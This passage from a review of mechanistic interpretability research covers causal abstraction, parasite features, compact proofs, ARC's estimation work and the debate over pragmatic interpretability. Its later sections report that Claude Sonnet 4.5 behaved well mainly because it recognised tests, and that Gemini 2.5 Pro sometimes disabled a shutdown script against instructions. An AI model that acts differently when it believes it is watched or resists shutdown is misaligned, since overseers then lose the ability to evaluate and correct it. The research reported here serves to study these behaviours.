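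Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They point out that Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem in the philosophy of mind, arguing that loose enough definitions make almost any physical system implement almost any computation. They keep a broad definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains the system's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs. A child who has learned the two-pairs task with shapes and faces should be able to do it with arrows, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child can tell them apart but still fails, the variable for "same" covers at most a narrower range of objects.

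Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own results support this reply. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the translation's training data, agreement on the two-names task broke down. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and others (2025), who found that variables located with linear translations helped predict how models handle unusual versions of a task, such as a question about whether a price in Turkish lira lies in a given range. Researchers still have to judge which new inputs to test. The learned translations did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so anyone who had tested only such sentences would have accepted the translations.

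### Linear translations can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps does not remove the problem. Suppose a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, but never uses g to choose the verb. Instead it uses a second number, n, which is −1 for a singular subject. The network chooses a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if n is positive.

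We can also describe each activation by the coordinates u = g and w = n − g, a linear and reversible change. "The man" has u = −1 and w = 0, and "the woman" has u = 1 and w = −2. Replacing u for "the man" with the value from "the woman" gives u = 1 and w = 0. Converting back gives n = w + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb's number only because the chosen coordinates link two unrelated directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

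They found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia 1B. That feature is implausible, but their other example came from a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B stored this carry as a variable, swapping in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change 91 to 81. Rotations could not find the variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could, and swaps made with that map changed the tens digit as required in most cases.

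Two checks suggest that this carry variable is not real. First, in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only when activations were moved along the perpendicular diagonal. By contrast, for subject-verb agreement, a feature that the model does use, ordinary prompts already lay in the regions that produce their own outputs. Second, removing the plane from the activations lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts.

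Makelov and others showed that swapping part of an activation can change the output through a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs do not activate. Wu and others replied that researchers can still use the swap to predict and control the model's behaviour. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to control the model, but it does not establish that the model normally computes its answer through that pathway.

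### Many explanations for one small network

Even with fixed standards, more than one explanation may fit the evidence. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since different dictionaries can fit the same activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined circuits and algorithms in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

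Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logic gate each neuron in a subset could represent. For example, a neuron whose activation is the sum of the two inputs can be 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR ("at least one input is 1") if the dividing line is between 0 and 1, and AND ("both are 1") if the line is between 1 and 2. They discarded readings that conflicted with what later neurons do, which left an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

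Starting from a candidate algorithm instead of a circuit still left many explanations. XOR can be computed as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map the variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

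XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, which suggests that richer tasks constrain explanations more. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. The researchers acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear at scale should show why.

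Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation. Researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. Physicists likewise use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities. Uniqueness matters more for a claim such as "the model computes XOR by ruling out the case where both inputs are 1", because other explanations that fit equally well contradict it.

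### Keeping claims within the evidence

Two papers from 2026 propose that researchers state more precisely what their experiments support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The table applies the ladder to the question of why a model refuses some requests.

| Question | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
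|---|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe predicts refusals | Refusal is readable at this layer | Whether the layer produces refusals |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | An intervention on a set of prompts | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
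| Would a different activation have produced a refusal on this prompt? | A comparison of outcomes for that one prompt | The change would have caused a refusal in this case | Other prompts |

Evidence for one row does not support a claim in the row below it. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often present probe results as if they described causes, and the average effect of an intervention as if it located the mechanism. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with a changed activation, but it is much harder to know that the change altered only the intended concept. Joshi and colleagues think researchers mostly cannot verify this without data in which the concept varies in a controlled way.

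They also want researchers to say which explanations their experiments cannot tell apart. For example, two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, an experiment on a network leaves a group of explanations that all fit the result, and a new kind of intervention may distinguish between some of them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule for publications, taken from econometrics. Under this rule, a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. A numbered section should list the assumptions behind the claim. For each main assumption, the paper should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a statement of what finding would count against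 it. The paper should also discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section listing its assumptions. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two, and three more did so in part. Their larger survey of 30 papers is weaker evidence because it used only abstracts and basic details of each paper, which cannot show whether the main text lists its assumptions, and because the two people who classified the papers often disagreed.

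The rule would require Wang and colleagues to state that the 26 heads in the two-names circuit include every route by which the model finds the name, that replacing signals does not activate other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu criticise them for not stating these assumptions, but the completeness test addresses the first, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest versions of that test. They also discovered the backup heads, a clear case in which the second assumption fails. Following the rule would have made this information easier to find by putting it in one place.

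Lin and Liu admit that such sections could become boilerplate. Disclosing an assumption also does not establish whether it is true. Researchers using distributed alignment search can disclose their assumption that the model stores its variables linearly, but the accuracy of the match does not test that assumption, as the parasite features show.

Interventions can rule out explanations that observation cannot, such as the algorithm that computes D₁ and then ignores it. But the result depends on which translations are allowed, and researchers choose those before running checks such as testing on new names or removing the supposed variable. A theory of how networks store features could limit that choice in advance. For Mess3, the theory already fixes every belief, so an intervention can move an activation from one predicted point to another. There is then far less room for the match to come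 from the translation itself than when researchers search for any map that produces the right answers.

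## Proofs about explanations of networks

An intervention tests an explanation only on the prompts that researchers try, while a proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody has run. If a network has finitely many possible inputs, researchers can always prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them and counting the errors. But this proof doesn't explain how the network works, and for most networks it would take far too long. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how strong a guarantee the shorter proof still gives. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for explanations of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found them, because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

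### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks each have one attention head and no MLP, and on average they answer 99.92% of inputs correctly. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

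In the trained networks, the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower number, wherever they appear in the list. It copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number dominates the output.

Knowing how the head combines numbers makes most of the checking unnecessary. Take the input 5, 40, 12, 7. If we ignore the order, the network prefers 40 to a given wrong answer when

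A + x₅ + x₁₂ > 0,

where A is the contribution of the largest number and the last one (40 and 7), and x₅ and x₁₂ are the contributions of the other two. Suppose the network also prefers 40 on the inputs 5, 40, 5, 7 and 12, 40, 12, 7. Then A + 2x₅ and A + 2x₁₂ are both positive, and so is their average, A + x₅ + x₁₂. The network must get the mixed input right, and nobody has to run it.

The proof therefore only has to check inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each in a few versions, and a list of ten numbers would have just as many. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

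| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees fall because a proof must assume the worst about everything it does not calculate. Gross and colleagues compare this to the usual test of a circuit, which replaces the signals outside the explanation with other values, except that a proof in effect uses whichever values would do the most harm. A lucky choice of replacement values can inflate a circuit's score in the usual test, but a valid bound can never exceed the true accuracy.

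The last two rows of the table differ only in their algebra. Suppose we need the lowest possible value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives −10, because f is lowest when y is 0 and g is lowest when y is 10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimum. They knew where to do this because they knew which parts of the network barely vary. A loose bound may come from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor explanation, so a tight bound is more reliable evidence about an explanation than a loose one.

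Across 102 proof strategies, those that used more of the explanation generally gave shorter proofs. The bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, although the clearest of these trends accounted for only 41% of the variation between networks. Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle *compounding structureless errors*. The head's table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it. The remainder is small, but if they simplified the four matrices separately to save computation, and assumed that the four remainders combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless. The sum of 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs is typically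 about 100, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and a larger network has many more places where errors can add up.

### Estimates that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the difficulty of proving that structure is absent. For example, nobody has been able to prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate and nobody has found a pattern that would change it.

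A *heuristic explanation* applies the same reasoning to a network. It treats parts of the network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and gives a best estimate that later discoveries can revise. ARC's heuristic estimates for the network that finds the largest of four numbers were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

ARC scores such an explanation by adding its length in bits to the *surprise* that remains once we have it, also measured in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on-or-off inputs, which always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 inputs could have given either answer, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits, for a total of 107. The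 full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. It takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete target that ARC set itself in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate this average at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation may be as hard for people to read as the weights.

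The potential gain is largest for rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, then anyone who knows this can calculate that it happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too rare to measure by running the network.

The conjecture is not fully formal, because it requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not precisely defined. Roughly, the algorithm may not extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose the explanation predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs that the algorithm checks. The algorithm may correct its estimate for those hundred inputs only, which hardly changes the average over all inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1.

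ARC's strongest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3. In deeper layers the sums are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm passes means and covariances from layer to layer, along with as many higher-order corrections as are needed for the required accuracy.

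Wu and colleagues prove that, to reach a mean squared error of ε² in a network of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as sampling uses for N inputs, it also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when those probabilities were a hundred times smaller than 1/N.

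The theorem bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithm often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware, and that it handles depth less well. More importantly, these networks are untrained. Training can make particular higher-order corrections important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track.

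Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC's researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. For one with 32 parameters, their estimate was roughly as good as one from sampling. In one with 432 parameters, they found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. But they could explain only five of its 16 neurons in this way, and could not adequately estimate the network's accuracy from what they knew. Jacob Hilton of ARC presented an earlier test, on language models with one to four layers, in *Low probability estimation*. Methods that search for rare outputs from outside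 the network beat a method that used its internals.

An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

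### Guarantees over a box of paraphrases

Guarantees are more practical for one layer and a small set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders in five families of language models. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers often use these substitutes to identify a model's features, so Ladner and Althoff asked how far a substitute can diverge from the model when someone rewords the input.

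They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word in each, and paraphrased the text before it. The mildest paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest came from a language model that rewrote the sentence. They recorded the activation at the chosen word for every paraphrase and found the smallest box containing the results. In GPT-2 small, this box includes every activation whose 768 numbers each lie between their lowest and highest recorded values. A program calculates a region guaranteed to contain the error for every point in the box. If no coordinate in that region is larger than δ, the error is at most δ for all of the box's infinitely many points.

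The program has to follow the model and its substitute together. Suppose an activation h lies between 1 and 2, and the autoencoder returns 0.9h + 0.1. The error is 0.1h − 0.1, which is never more than 0.1. If the program tracked only the separate ranges, 1 to 2 for h and 1 to 1.9 for the reconstruction, it would have to allow for an error of 1. Nonlinear steps still cause some loss of precision. For inputs between −1 and 1, the program can replace ReLU(z) with 0.5z plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5. Ladner and Althoff therefore also searched each box for the largest error they could find. The true worst case lies between that error and the proven bound.

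The error was generally larger in later layers in every family of models tested. The errors found by searching grew along with the proven bounds, so loose bounds do not explain the growth. Part of the growth may come from scale, because δ is an absolute error and activations tend to be larger in later layers.

They then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the error region. At layer 6 the proven bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active entries fell from 74 to 14. The median bound was still about 50, even though the boxes typically extend only about 0.7 from their centres. On boxes that extend only 0.01 from their centres, retraining nearly tripled the median bound. The autoencoder became more robust to rewording but somewhat less accurate near the original sentence.

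**Do the same features stay active?** Ladner and Althoff took the 20 strongest entries for each original sentence and calculated how much the strength of every entry could change within the box. If an entry's strength cannot fall below 4, for example, and fewer than 20 others could reach 4, it is certain to stay in the top 20. Only two or three of the 20 were certain to stay, even after retraining.

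The other 17 or 18 do not necessarily disappear when someone rewords a sentence, because a box contains many activations that no paraphrase produces. If two paraphrases give the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box around them also contains (1, 1) and (0, 0). In the paper's leading example, about culturing a sample in a laboratory, Ladner and Althoff searched the box and found a point where all four biology-related entries dropped out of the eight strongest in Gemma 2 2B. They do not show that any sentence reaches that point.

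The underlying model may also cause some of the instability. It changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the mildest paraphrases, so a faithful autoencoder should sometimes show different features too. The top-20 result is best read as a test of stability, which doesn't settle whether the features were correct.

The method also does not yet prove anything about a whole model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from recorded activations. To link the layers, they would have to prove that every input in one layer's box produces an output inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small for that.

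Ladner and Althoff added steps to an existing verification program and used generative AI tools to write those steps in Lean, the proof-checking language that Nelson and colleagues used for their theorem on sparse autoencoders. Lean confirmed that each added step never underestimates the error. The guarantee still relies on the existing program being correct.

A tight bound would not determine what the features mean. The program could certify both four-direction dictionaries for the circle of months with a δ of 0, although they describe March with different entries. An autoencoder that kept the same entries active for every text would do perfectly on the top-20 test, so Ladner and Althoff also check the reconstruction.

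Feature labels are harder to prove correct, because a proof needs a mathematical statement to prove. Gross and colleagues could prove how often a network finds the largest of four numbers because "the largest of four numbers" has a mathematical definition. One of the entries in the laboratory example has the label "mold growth and health implications", which a language model wrote. To prove that label correct, someone would first have to define mathematically which texts are about mould.

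## The dispute over how much theory interpretability needs

Most of what people want to know about language models has no mathematical definition, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some want a mathematical theory of how networks learn, or at least clearer concepts. Others think they can do useful work without either, and a few think the search for mechanisms is a mistake.

### A physics to go with the biology

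Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training that they call *learning mechanics*. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's error, without accounting for every weight, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In this comparison, the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be psychology.

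Simon and colleagues want their theory, learning mechanics, to start from the training procedure, make quantitative statements and predict the results of simple experiments. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, though not in every detail. It should also be simple, useful and explicit about where it stops working. They expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted networks, which is awkward for interpretability because most of the exact results about features, such as the waves in networks that add modulo p, come from small networks.

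In return, the theory would tell interpretability researchers when four of their working assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it says | What researchers have so far |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Features correspond to directions in activation space | Garg and colleagues' bounds on how many features a layer can store this way |
| Locality | Features and circuits occupy particular components | Méloux and colleagues' finding that many circuits explain one small network equally well |
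| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs | Theorems about sparse autoencoders that take it for granted |
| Compositionality | Networks build complex computations from simpler parts | Shai and colleagues' finding that small transformers track independent processes separately |

Simon and colleagues think interpretability has stayed mostly qualitative because meaningful categories are hard to express as formulas. Nobody can write down a function that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

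The clearest practical success of this kind of theory concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Under the usual settings, the best rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at full size, which is expensive. A theory of very wide networks shows how to rescale the settings so that the best rate barely changes with width. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the result for a large one.

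*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some theory will emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics does not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it is less ambitious than even moderate versions of interpretability, and nobody could use it to audit a model. In the reviewer's view, most of its results explain what experimenters already knew. Engineers had also told the reviewer that the academic theory did not help them with language models. In a later discussion, the reviewer asked for a distinctive insight, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, that would separate the new theory from older ones that failed.

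*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracted the review. The reviewer had credited the learning-rate result to one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, and then found that it grew out of years of cumulative work on very wide networks. That work had to settle how to scale a layer's output, which determines whether such networks learn features. If a theory scales the output of a layer with N neurons by 1/√N, each weight moves by only about 1/√N during training, and in the limit of infinite width the features stay at their random starting values. If it scales the output by 1/N instead, the weights move by an amount that does not shrink with N, and the network learns features. The first theory is elegant, but the networks it describes learn no features to interpret. The reviewer still considers it "far from established" that theory will explain which features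 networks learn.

Karkada and colleagues' work on the months partly answers both complaints, because they derived the shape of a particular feature and predicted curves nobody had looked for. But their proofs cover only word vectors.

Critics say that decades of theory have produced little, but Simon and colleagues reply that the success of deep learning is recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by saying that theories of single parts, such as the learning rate, already help. Some sceptics expect AI to work out the theory before people do, but Simon and colleagues expect human scientists to work with AI for a while. They also argue that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves.

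A commenter on the review thought that if a sophisticated account of training explains so little about language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer answered that the learner must matter too, since no amount of data will teach a rock anything. The derivation of the month circle depends on both, combining word counts with a proof about which patterns in those counts training picks up.

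### Why a finished model may not be enough

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, object that most interpretability research describes models that have already been trained. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it, or whether it would appear again if GPT-2 small were retrained from different random weights. They also don't learn why training produced it.

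The title refers to film crews who leave mistakes for the editors to correct. OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". It secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

Biderman and colleagues propose three signs of progress: researchers learn to forecast a model's properties before training ends, then to correct a training run that is going wrong, and finally to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already forecast average error but seldom forecast anything else. In one encouraging result, partly trained versions of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which text the final version would memorise. Biderman and colleagues admit that such abilities do not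 prove understanding, because someone could make a good forecast by fitting a curve to earlier runs.

This is a good reason to study training, but not a strong reason to avoid studying finished models. Simon and colleagues cite the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, but William Harvey described how the heart pumps blood around the body in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about that particular model, and most outside researchers never see its training.

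### What counts as a lie

Williams and colleagues describe a case in which philosophers questioned what an experiment had shown. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Their paper's title said that the model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes often relied on features that were only correlated with truth in the training examples. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if it guides the system's behaviour. Partly in response, Marks and Tegmark built better datasets, found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and shifted activations along it. The models then treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

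An argument about the word "belief" helped to produce a better experiment, but it did not produce a lie detector. On the usual definitions, a liar states something while believing it to be false, and a deceiver intends to cause a false belief. A model that writes fiction or plays a role says false things without doing either.

Williams and colleagues also argue that networks have no single correct division into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells and organs, and none of these levels is the correct one. The best level depends on whether someone wants to control a model, predict its behavior or detect deception.

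Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more willing to say that interpretability has a single target. They think a network that handles new inputs well must have found regularities in its data, and so contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's steps layer by layer. This is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which compares only outputs. They agree that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose.

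Their definition requires a translation between the steps of an explanation and the activations of a network, but Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm will match if the translation is unrestricted. The programme also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They present it as an unproven precondition for success.

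### Judging methods by their use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of complete reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told the podcast host Rob Wiblin a few months earlier that he no longer expected to understand models fully and saw interpretability as one tool among several. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

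Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for judging methods by how well they do on tasks like this.

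The team draws a similar lesson from its own work. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active entries, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on a few dictionary entries to cope better with unfamiliar data, and they generally did not. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for.

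Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's reasoning and change its prompt, without looking inside the network. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down partway through, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between two instructions. When the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted.

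The team acknowledges that they are giving up "in a strictly technical sense." They think part of the field should continue with basic science, but that curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its value justifies.

The Sonnet example also shows where pragmatists still depend on theory. The 8% figure is evidence that the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, but only if the subtracted direction represents awareness of tests and little else. If the direction also represented concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour. The team acknowledges this possibility but doubts that it happened. To settle whether it did, researchers need to know what a direction represents, which the definitions of a feature are supposed to explain.

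### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal one fact at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often exposes mistaken assumptions the programmer had never thought to check. Gao also argues that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

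Pragmatists often say that the ambitious goal offers no way to measure progress. Gao replies that the field has demanding tests, that every current method scores zero on the strictest, and that researchers can therefore make progress by passing steadily harder ones. One proposed test would replace a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations of its features, then check whether the model still performs as well.

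Gao points to his own team's progress. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names has 1,664 channels, 64 in each of its attention heads. OpenAI's newer circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. But the team found them in models it had trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison favours the newer work. He also says neurons picked at random from those models are much harder to understand than the ones in the circuits.

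A critic in the comments asked Gao what "full understanding" could mean. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even someone answering one question at a time, with as long as they needed, would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer before they could be certain. ARC reached a similar conclusion when it gave up on provable guarantees for large networks. The critic also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if a good but uncertain answer is enough.

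*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) turns the criticism around. It argues that looking inside models takes extra work, yet researchers who do it must compete with methods that only examine outputs. The work that wins this comparison continues, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The two sides mostly disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive and how much they will resemble today's. If they arrive soon and are similar, methods that work now with little effort are valuable. If they arrive later or look quite different, it matters more to know why a method works.

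### Whether there are mechanisms to find

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the premise both camps started from. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems in which no small set of parts explains the whole, like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracking individual molecules. If a paragraph could explain the behaviour of a frontier model, whose weights take up terabytes, someone could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

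Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but it responded to another type when researchers tried a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding and changing patterns spread across many neurons, such as one for honesty.

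The list is fair, but it does not establish that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a researcher at Stanford, gives counterexamples. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of a rival to the transformer, and a discovery about the internals of image models led to a fix that improved them. Williams and colleagues also reject the complaint that the field is reductionist, because a mechanism can exist at any level. By that standard, a pattern spread over thousands of neurons is also part of a mechanism. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is then equally a success for Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach and for DeepMind's.

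Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument is stronger, though it applies to whole models rather than to individual behaviours. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found do much of Llama's adding, but the model still got some sums right without them, so other parts must contribute. The DeepMind team believes that networks are generally like this, with some readable structure behind their main behaviour and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team is content to work with the readable part, while Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to fail because of the tail.

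### Looking first

Lindsey's team at Anthropic prefers to explore a question, such as what a chatbot's "assistant" character consists of, with every available tool until it understands what is going on. It uses objective tasks to check the result but finds them less helpful along the way. The DeepMind team considers this group of five unusually successful, but recommends that most researchers limit their exploration, often to about two weeks, and then show that their findings help with some task.

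A commenter on DeepMind's post thought even this was too restrictive, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and a rule that projects must produce benefits within ten years would have discouraged them. The month circle fits this view well, since researchers noticed it before any theory predicted it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that nobody observes without a theory. A researcher who explores a model with a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once. Choosing a TopK autoencoder adds the assumption that weakly active features seldom matter. Similarly, a model's representation of the Othello board looked nonlinear to one group and linear to another, depending on how they labelled the discs. This is a reason to state assumptions and vary them, but not to wait for a finished theory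 before exploring a model.

### Engines, wings and a moth

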